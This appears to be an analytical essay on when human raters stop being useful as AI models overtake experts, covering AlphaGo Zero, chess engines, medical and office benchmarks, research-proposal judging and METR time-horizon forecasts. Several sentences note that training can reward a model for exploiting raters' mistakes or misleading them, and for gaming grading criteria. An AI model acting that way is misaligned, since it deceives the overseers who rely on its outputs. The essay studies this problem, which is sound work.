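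AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. For each position, a neural network estimates how promising each move is and how likely the current player is to win. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would choose. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine who won. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner more accurately. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

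AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself. During training it rediscovered many standard human sequences, and later it played some previously unknown variations more often.

To find out how useful human games were for training, the team trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of amateur games. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

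| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network played better Go, overtaking it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught network was also better at predicting who would win, according to the paper's table of results, though this contradicts a sentence in the text. A test that ranked the two networks by agreement with professional moves would have picked the weaker player. Tests of AI judges have the same problem when people are no longer the best reference.

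However, agreement with people did not always fall as play improved. A larger self-taught network that trained for 40 days played better still and predicted 51.3% of the professionals' moves. A stronger player will sometimes agree with people more, because some human choices are the best moves.

Human games gave the second network an early lead. But the experiment compared human games alone with self-play alone, so it did not test whether combining them would be best. A match between AlphaGo Zero and another program, AlphaGo Master, is a closer test because Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. Master also had some features that people had designed. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11, close to the score of about 87% expected from their Elo ratings of 5,185 and 4,858. The result suggests that the human material was no longer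 needed. It does not suggest that the human games themselves held Master back, because the two programs differed in several ways.

### Nineteen months and two decades

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017 (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). Seven weeks later, it introduced AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess. AlphaZero learned from the rules alone, then beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

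| Game | Machine beats a leading player | Later event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | March 2016 | A self-taught program surpasses one that learned from human games, October 2017 | 19 months |
| Chess | May 1997 | A self-taught program surpasses one with hand-written rules, December 2017 | 20 years and 7 months |
| Chess | May 1997 | Stockfish's developers delete the hand-written rules, July 2023 | 26 years and 2 months |

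These dates are approximate. DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper in April 2017, so the program existed within 13 months of the match with Lee. In chess, AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on very different hardware in their first comparison. In a longer match, where the hardware still differed, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six, according to DeepMind (2018). That is a lead of about 50 Elo points over the version of Stockfish that had won a leading engine championship in 2016.

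The lag was longer in chess mainly because no method yet existed for playing at that level without human knowledge. Deep Blue won by examining 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules people had designed. Programmers could make such an engine stronger with faster computers and better rules, so human knowledge remained part of the design. When AlphaGo arrived, neural networks could already learn from self-play, so its developers only had to show that they could leave out the human games.

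A lack of money and interest may have contributed to the delay. Kasparov writes that IBM shut down Deep Blue soon after its win and that other chess projects lost their sponsors. In 2010, he complained that every new program still used the basic ideas of the 1960s and 1970s. By 2018, AlphaZero had replaced the hand-written part of that design.

Most of the two-decade lag in chess was therefore the time it took for a new method to be developed. Once the method had worked in Go, it took only weeks to reach chess. A forecast based on these lags has to account for whether a method for replacing the raters already exists, as well as when the model overtook them.

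The essayist Gwern Branwen disagrees with Kasparov about what to expect from teams of people and machines. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reproduces comments in which Gwern argues that such teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. He thinks they would have been useful in chess for even less time if serious research had continued after Deep Blue. He considers it irresponsible to have presented these teams as a stable future for human work, because engines were always going to improve until their human partners made the team worse.

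A decade is a reasonable estimate for fast chess, where Kasparov's experiment was in 1998 and the narrow human lead in 2014 could have been luck. It looks too short for correspondence chess. Gwern's figure for Go is less certain, because it depends on whether a champion could have spotted AlphaGo's occasional misjudgments, such as the one that made it lose a game to Lee.

One reader objected that we can't learn much about human work in general from games with fixed options and full information. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had willingly generalised from chess while human-machine teams had the advantage. That is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection.

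In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, written after AlphaZero's success, Kasparov (2018) accepted that machines could be experts and not just tools for experts. He still favoured humans and machines working together, because an AI system sometimes misses exceptions to the patterns it has learned. Gwern is right that people stopped improving the average chess move, but Kasparov's argument is about rare failures. The strongest evidence for it came later, from Go.

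### Where people stayed useful

In 2022, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the new program. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the stones as safe until it was too late to save them.

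Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play. KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, but researchers later found others that worked.

A person could thus beat a program that played better than he did in almost every ordinary position, although it took another program to find the weakness. KataGo would have found many more mistakes in Pelrine's usual play than he could find in KataGo's. Raters who are much less accurate than an AI judge might be useful in a similar way if a developer asks them to examine the cases where the judge is likely to fail. In chess, such a search could start with the contradictions that Fluri and colleagues found in Leela Chess Zero.

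StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It had first learned by imitating people's play in nearly a million recorded games. During self-play, training also discouraged it from moving too far from human strategies. Versions that did not use human games did much worse.

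The human games helped because StarCraft has an enormous number of possible actions, and many good plans produce an advantage only after several minutes. A program that starts with random actions is unlikely to find a complete plan, but AlphaStar could learn plans from the human games and then improve them. AlphaStar was not clearly better than the best professionals, so we can't tell from StarCraft whether the games would have stayed useful long after a program surpassed human players. Still, its training suggests that raters or human examples can stay useful longer in tasks where a model would rarely discover a good answer by trial and error.

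Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. In 2021, Meta researchers trained a program from scratch on a version without conversation. Its strategy worked well with copies of itself but poorly with programs that had learned from people. Playing Diplomacy well requires predicting the other players, and people follow conventions that self-play may never discover.

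Meta's Cicero, which played Diplomacy and negotiated in English, learned from tens of thousands of human games and the messages players sent in them. In 2022, it played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The human data was useful because it recorded how people behave, so better play by the program would not have made it obsolete, although a change in people's habits could have. For the same reason, preference labels that record people's tastes should last longer than labels meant to identify the correct answer.

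People can also learn from the machines that overtook them. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that were absent from human games but simple enough to teach. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four did better the second time. With so few players and no comparison group, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new ideas rather than practice.

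Engines have also improved human chess more generally. Kasparov notes that they gave young players a strong opponent at home, even in countries with few coaches. Bobby Fischer's record as the youngest grandmaster stood from 1958 to 1991, but had been broken twenty times by 2010. Raters may likewise become more skilled as models improve, so a developer should train and retest them before deciding that their judgments are no longer useful. But chess players did not catch up with engines, so training raters may delay the point at which their data stops being useful, but not prevent it.

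### Why preference data may age differently

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go correctly determined the winner of each of the 4.9 million games it played. Scoring a game took almost no computation, and no strategy could get a loss counted as a win. A model that writes business plans has no such reliable signal to learn from, since a plan may take years to succeed or fail, and luck affects the result. A model that writes code can get feedback closer to Go's when the code has reliable tests.

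Chess programmers could therefore remove human judgment and still measure progress toward their goal. If Stockfish's developers had been wrong about the old rules, they would have found out from 100,000 test games. But a developer who stops using raters to judge advice on difficult personal decisions may lose the only direct evidence of what good advice is. Human data for this kind of work will probably stay useful for longer than the estimated 19 months.

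The decline could also go unnoticed for longer with raters than it did in chess. Edwards could count his wins and see how hard it had become to beat other players who used engines. A rater gets no result after a comparison, and the labels look the same whether or not they contain any information. Training on those labels can also reward a model for exploiting the rater's mistakes, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Chess engines were not rewarded for making bad moves look good to their human partners.

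Raters choose between finished answers, while Go players contributed moves and Stockfish's programmers contributed rules. The closest parallel to raters is correspondence chess players who choose between moves suggested by engines. Human judgment lasted longest in correspondence chess, which is encouraging for developers who have skilled raters and can give them plenty of time. But Edwards was among the best correspondence players in the world and had days to consider a move, whereas Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage.

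In chess and Go, everyone also agrees on what it means to win. Kasparov was pleased that AlphaZero played in an open, aggressive style like his own. The conventional wisdom had been that near-perfect programs would play dry games and mostly draw. The results against Stockfish established how strong AlphaZero was, but someone would still have had to ask spectators whether they liked watching it.

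## Experts against current models in medicine, office work and research

A referral letter or a research plan has no clear result the way a chess game does, so studies that compare experts with models on professional work usually rely on other experts to grade it. In most recent studies of medicine and office work, models did better than the experts they were compared with. Very few studies have tested whether those experts can still judge the models' work, which matters more to someone paying for their labels.

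### Physicians against models on clinical questions

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models answer clinicians' questions. It contains 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots, and physicians wrote grading criteria for each case. A criterion might award 5 points for warning that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, or deduct 4 for recommending the drug anyway. An AI model decides which criteria each answer meets. The score for a case is the points earned, minus deductions, divided by the positive points available. An answer that earns 8 of 10 positive points but loses 4 for a mistake scores 40%.

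Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on a set of clinical cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. On the same cases, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff.

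OpenAI built the test and its own models came first, which is a reason for caution. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, ran their own company's medical system on the same cases and put the sampling error of a score at about 2.3 points. If the physicians' score is equally uncertain and varies independently, the gap between two scores has an error of about 3.3 points. GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the physicians could then be luck, but the clinician product's 15.3-point lead is too large for that.

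Scores also moved by several points for reasons that had little to do with medical skill. In 115 of the cases, the user asks a follow-up question. Showing the system the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised its score by five or six points, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco could not find out which method OpenAI had used. The choice of AI grader mattered about as much. One version of their system scored 61.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and the same answers scored 67.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the system runs on Gemini models, Gemini 2.5 Pro may be biased towards its answers, or it may give higher scores in general. If GPT-5.4 is biased towards answers from OpenAI's models, part of OpenAI's lead over the physicians comes from the grading.

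The test also deducts about 3 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent collection of medical tests, keeps this adjustment because length can influence automated grading. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco cut their system's answers by about 1,600 characters, the penalty fell by about 4.7 points, but GPT-5.4's score rose by only 1.1 and Gemini's fell by 1.9. The shorter answers had probably lost some content that the criteria rewarded.

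Another objection is that the cases are unusual. Doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses wrote about a third of them, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they would without over-sampling, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on everyday questions. This selection probably doesn't favor the models over physicians, though, because nobody chose questions for being ones that physicians get wrong. One version of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 76.4 on typical cases and 56.1 on difficult ones. If the difficult cases are the ones OpenAI over-sampled, correcting for that would raise the system's overall score from 66 to about 72.

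In a later OpenAI study, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians again wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' on every quality it considered, including accuracy, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs.

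Patel objects in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that ratings like these probably measure communication, not clinical reasoning. This doesn't invalidate the result, because spotting a warning sign takes more than good communication. But the panel could only mark down the errors it noticed. The same limit applies to the doctors who tried ChatGPT for Clinicians before its launch and rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate.

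These studies place the performance crossover for written clinical questions no later than the first half of 2026, for physicians working without AI. Neither tested the judging crossover. The nearest evidence comes from the original 2025 HealthBench, as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades matched each other. By that measure, a model could already apply physicians' criteria about as well as a physician could.

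In the same study, doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors.

### Diagnoses that somebody can check

A published medical case includes a final diagnosis, so a study of diagnosis can use it as ground truth, whereas HealthBench Professional uses criteria. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors that questions a simulated patient, orders tests, debates the results and settles on a diagnosis. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's comparison of this system with generalist physicians.

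The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and web search. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

In an earlier version of the study, which Microsoft published in 2025, 21 generalists worked without textbooks or colleagues. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) argued that this removed the core resources of modern medicine and that the group was too small to support broad conclusions. In the published study, references raised the physicians' accuracy by 14 points, but that is less than a quarter of the 61 points by which unaided physicians trailed the AI.

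The complaint about who the physicians were is harder to answer. In a hospital, a generalist would pass a case this hard to a specialist or a team, and the study tested neither. The study therefore dates the performance crossover for generalists only. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

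Researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same hospital had already tested an OpenAI reasoning model. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included the records of real emergency patients. OpenAI did not run this study, so a developer's interest in good results is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

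A doctor who finds the right diagnosis in 36% of hard cases might still recognise it when someone else proposes it, or might believe a fluent argument for the wrong one. Microsoft's 304 cases could show which is more common. MAI-DxO misdiagnosed about 52 of them, and physicians could choose between each wrong diagnosis and the right one, with both argued equally well. Fifty-two pairs would be enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from chance, but not 60%.

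### Office work

GDPval, which Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished version of each, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compared that version with a model's, without knowing which was which.

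The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count in the model's favour, so a score of 50% does not mean that the two sides are level. Even so, the performance crossover has passed for these tasks, because GPT-5.4 lost only 17% of comparisons and must have won more often than it lost unless about two-thirds were ties.

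Each GDPval task came with complete instructions and any files it needed, and the model had one attempt. This format suits models in one respect, because it leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants, which takes up much of a professional's day.

GDPval also measured how often its judges agreed, which is rare. Two professionals agreed on 71% of comparisons, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with professionals on 66%. If these were two-way choices with independent errors, each professional would be right about 82% of the time and the AI grader about 75%. This conversion is rough because it ignores ties and shared mistakes, but it suggests that in 2025 the AI grader was still less accurate than people in the occupation. That grader is now old, and newer ones may have overtaken the professionals.

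A blind choice between two documents also combines several judgments. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A developer who collects such labels should have graders record accuracy separately. Otherwise graders may prefer a well-formatted spreadsheet with a wrong total, and training on their choices will produce more spreadsheets like it.

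### Where trained readers and the public disagree about prose

Writing is the clearest case of two groups of raters judging the same model differently. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do the same. Twenty-eight trained writers and 131 ordinary readers compared the passages blind.

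When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages for both quality and style. Ordinary readers had no consistent preference. A developer with only the ordinary readers' labels would have missed the difference the trained readers saw and concluded that the models had caught up.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. Expert readers now reversed their earlier judgment and preferred the machine's passages on both counts, and ordinary readers' preferences shifted the same way. One automatic detector had flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages as machine-written but flagged only 3% of the new ones, so the extra training had probably removed habits that the expert readers disliked. For short imitations, the performance crossover therefore came after further training on human writing, even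 among expert readers.

Ordinary readers sometimes prefer AI writing for reasons that an expert would reject. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that people with little experience of poetry rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by famous poets. The researchers suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers saw the difficulty of the poets' work as a fault. Whether the readers are wrong depends on the product. Their labels are good data for greeting cards, where the readers' own taste is the ground truth, but a developer would need raters trained in poetry for a literary magazine.

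### Judging research proposals

In research, AI does best at work that a computer can score. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment in which AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten faults in models, such as deception and flattery, all measurable with public tests. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop theirs.

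The same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested work that has no such score, namely choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. (It is unrelated to the study of graphic designers with the same name.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, and each proposal was scored by four of them. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, then an hour to discuss them in pairs and revise their scores.

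Researchers' first judgments about which of two proposals was better agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues built their test from judgments of this kind, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would pick the labelled answer 77% of the time in the 92 pairs that remained.

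The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. In a post about the study, Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions warned against this. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points.

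Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models that saw the examples often relied on crude rules, such as favoring the techniques a particular researcher liked.

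Readers of the post fairly objected that the researchers could talk to each other while the models could not, and that both sides worked quickly, with people spending about ten minutes on each proposal. Baig and colleagues accept that it would be more exact to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. The 77% also comes from pairs of proposals on which one researcher was already sure, so it overstates how well researchers judge an average pair. The 92 pairs reuse just 50 proposals, so chance could have affected the results a lot.

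A larger problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the answer key is what researchers preferred. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them, as an AI judge would in the translation contests. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reviewers' scores for 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine learning conference. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, which requires no experts but also rewards fashionable topics.

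Even so, the two August studies are good evidence that people can remain strong at judging work after machines have taken over much of doing it. The most likely reason is that the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could run a test to see whether a method worked, while a judge of proposals has no such feedback. If so, raters should stay useful longest on work that nobody can score, although that is also where it is hardest to prove that their judgments are still right.

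In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion between raters can correct both problems. In another 23%, the two researchers expected an experiment to produce different results, which more discussion may not resolve. Paying for an hour of discussion made sense only because the researchers also recorded how confident they were, which allowed most of the labels to be discarded.

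### Why experts who lose can still write the criteria

Physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench Professional, and models then outscored physicians on them. Physicians could write criteria for answers better than their own because listing what a good answer needs is easier than remembering to include all of it in a single reply.

Suppose a complete answer to a clinical question contains ten important points. Physicians know eight of them, but each physician thinks of any given one only 60% of the time, and so mentions about five. If three physicians combine their lists, they will include each of the eight about 94% of the time, or between seven and eight points in total. A model that reliably covers six points beats the typical physician, but the combined list still includes points the model missed.

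Reading models' answers also helps the physicians, because an answer can remind them of a point they would have forgotten or show them a mistake they would not have thought to forbid. More than 260 physicians working with OpenAI have reviewed over 700,000 model responses, and OpenAI turns their comments into criteria.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco's results suggest that these lists contain knowledge that models lack. They found that 94% of the positive points their system had missed concerned specialist knowledge. The physicians scored lower on average but knew many things that the system did not. Some of the missed points may be one physician's preference, which a second physician could check by reading the same criteria.

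Criteria also stay useful longer than labels. A label loses value when models stop writing answers like the two it compares, but a criterion such as "Asks whether the patient is pregnant" still applies to next year's model. *ProfBench* (2025) extends the approach to other fields, with criteria that require professional knowledge both to satisfy and to grade.

The method fails when the experts don't know what a better answer would contain. In the example, no physician knows the last two of the ten points. A model that covers all ten scores no higher than one that covers only the other eight, and a penalty for length could make it score lower. If physicians believe the opposite of one of those two points, they will deduct marks for a true statement. Adding physicians to the panel recovers points that some of them forget, but it doesn't help when none of them know a point.

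Criteria also work badly when quality depends on how they are weighed against each other. The safety researchers all had the same written guidance, but their first judgments agreed barely more often than chance. About a fifth of their disagreements arose because they weighted a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A list of criteria for good prose would have the same problem.

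To watch for the first kind of failure, a developer can take the highest-scoring answers, mark every statement that no criterion covers, and pay a specialist to check those statements against the medical literature. If many are correct and important, the model's answers now include points that the people who wrote the criteria did not think of, and the score has stopped measuring further progress. Scores close to the maximum are another warning, but the best system in April 2026 was still far from it, at 59.0. Models that train on the criteria can also raise their scores by learning the wording.

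The table gives the date of the evidence, so models may have passed a threshold earlier. "Passed" applies only to the experts in each study.

| Domain and experts | Date | Performance crossover | Judging crossover | Point of no added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical questions, physicians with web access | April–June 2026 | Passed | About level in 2025 when applying written criteria; otherwise untested | Untested |
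| Diagnosis in simulated cases, generalists with references | October 2026 | Passed | Untested | Untested |
| Well-specified office tasks, experienced professionals | March 2026 | Passed | Not passed in 2025; no later measurement | Untested |
| Short literary imitations, trained writers | 2025 | Passed only after training on the author's complete works | Untested | Untested |
| Safety research with measurable results, experienced researchers | August 2026 | Passed | Untested | Untested |
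| Choosing between safety proposals, researchers after discussion | August 2026 | Untested | Not passed | Not passed |

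## Estimating how long a group of raters will remain useful

Hiring and training better raters takes months, so a developer needs to know roughly when the current ones will stop being useful. The basic estimate is a distance divided by a speed:

time left = (pool's limit − model's level) / rate of improvement

The model's level is the difficulty of the work it can do now. The pool's limit is the hardest work that the raters can judge with acceptable accuracy, such as 75%. Raters who spend half an hour on each label and judge a model that can do one-hour programming tasks might remain useful for about eight more months. By the same arithmetic, the best public models of November 2026 passed those raters' limit about nine months ago.

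Changing the assumptions behind either figure could move it by a year or more. Neither figure includes the effect of AI judges, which may make the raters unnecessary before the work becomes too hard for them.

### Putting raters and models on one scale

The most developed scale for this purpose measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

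METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors do each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve:

P(model succeeds) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 20% of four-hour tasks.

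A 50% success rate is a sensible benchmark for preference data. A model learns most from a label when one answer works and the other doesn't, and two independent attempts differ most often, half the time, when each has a 50% chance of success. Real tasks produce fewer such pairs. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third. Only the remaining third could produce both a success and a failure, so at most about a sixth of random pairs would have contained one of each.

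A developer can fit a similar curve to the raters, using pairs with known answers at several task lengths. Raters who guess are still right half the time, so this curve falls to 50% instead of zero:

rater accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 / (1 + (t / L)^b)

The pool's limit, *L*, is the task length at which raters are right 75% of the time, and *b* sets how steeply their accuracy changes with task length. Repeating the test on each major version of the model shows how fast *h* is growing and whether *L* is constant. *L* may change because training changes which flaws are left to find.

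Task length is a bad scale for work such as short medical answers, where a hard question takes no longer to answer than an easy one. For such work, the developer can give the raters and an AI judge the same known-answer pairs and track each side's log-odds of being correct, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is accuracy. Suppose the raters' accuracy fell from 78% to 75% over six months while the judge's rose from 60% to 65%. The gap in log-odds shrank from 0.86 to 0.48. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the judging crossover will come about seven and a half months later, with both sides at 71% accuracy.

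Two tests are a weak basis for such a forecast. With 330 separate pairs for each of the four measurements, chance could explain the whole change. With 1,250 pairs each, the crossover could still be about 5 to 21 months away, even if the developer knew today's gap exactly. Fitting a line to four or five tests is much more reliable.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, measured how long machines took to cross the range of human ability in several tasks. Machines took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play in draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional play in StarCraft. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives a figure of more than 30 years for Go, and the corresponding study of chess gives about 49.

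Machines crossed the range of human performance much faster in image recognition. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. Machines took over 14 years to match an untrained person, then only three more to match a trained one. Slow progress toward the level of the weakest raters is therefore not evidence that the strongest will remain useful for long.

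These times suggest how much longer human ratings would have stayed useful if a developer had replaced its least skilled raters with its most skilled. If the 49 years in chess began with a 1957 program rated at about 800, machines gained about 42 Elo points a year to reach Garry Kasparov's 2,851. At that rate, replacing club players rated 1,600 with masters rated 2,400 would have added 19 years. At the current pace of AI progress in software, replacing raters with people who can check tasks four times as long would add about seven months.

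The historical figures are rough. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that researchers tested some programs only against experts, so it is hard to say when those programs passed beginners. The figures also show when programs reached a level of performance, which can be well before human knowledge stops being useful. In chess, it stayed useful long after Deep Blue's win. The figures are more useful as evidence that rates differ at least tenfold between domains than as a guide to any rate in 2026.

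### The current rate in software

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Those two figures alone would imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but they come from different tasks.

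Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can usually score the results. The human times come from contractors who had never seen the project. METR compares them to new hires and says its estimates are probably longer than an expert would need. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do whatever an experienced employee does in 27 hours.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reanalyzes the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in those estimates could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR's choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of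 the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Since the scale is logarithmic, the formula becomes:

time left = doubling time × log₂(pool's limit / model's horizon)

### A worked example

Suppose raters have 30 minutes per label, and checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time needed to do it. They can then check tasks that take up to five hours. A model with a one-hour horizon must double that horizon about 2.3 times to reach five hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes a little over eight months.

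Tripling the time per label to 90 minutes raises the limit to 15 hours. This adds less than six months, the time it takes for about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). The developer pays three times as much for every label from the day it makes the change, so it makes sense to wait until the raters need the extra time.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Pool's limit | Time left |
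|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 8.4 months |
| Checking takes a twentieth of the time | 10 hours | 12.0 months |
| Checking takes a fifth of the time | 2.5 hours | 4.8 months |
| Checking takes half the time | 1 hour | None |
| Raters have 90 minutes per label | 15 hours | 14.1 months |
| Horizons double every 2.9 months (89 days) | 5 hours | 6.8 months |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 5 hours | 16.3 months |
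| The model's true horizon is 2.3 hours | 5 hours | 4.0 months |
| The model's true horizon is 26 minutes | 5 hours | 12.7 months |
| The model's horizon is 27 hours | 5 hours | Passed 8.8 months ago |

The one-tenth ratio is an assumption, and it affects the answer as much as anything in the table. A developer can measure it instead by giving raters pairs with known answers under several time limits and finding the shortest limit at which they are right 75% of the time.

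Raters don't become useless on the day the model reaches their limit. If *b* is 1 and they always judge tasks as long as the model's horizon, their accuracy declines like this:

| Months from now | Model's horizon | Rater accuracy | Labels needed, compared with raters at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 92% | 0.4 times |
| 3.6 | 2 hours | 86% | 0.5 times |
| 8.4 | 5 hours | 75% | 1 |
| 12.0 | 10 hours | 67% | about 2 times |
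| 15.6 | 20 hours | 60% | about 6 times |
| 19.2 | 40 hours | 56% | about 20 times |

This curve treats every failure to judge as a guess, so it is too optimistic for raters whom the model has learned to mislead.

At a horizon of 27 hours, raters who can check work in a tenth of the time it takes to do need 2.7 hours for each label. If the trend continues, each label will take an eight-hour day by about May 2027. Few developers could afford many such labels, so giving raters more time will help only briefly for software tasks this long.

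### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that horizons on test tasks are a poor guide to horizons on real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares test horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon implied by METR's trend was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

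If the factor of 33 also applied at 50% success, the 27-hour horizon would shrink to about 50 minutes of real work. That is a difference of about 18 months, so the raters in the example would remain useful for another nine months instead of having stopped being useful nine months ago.

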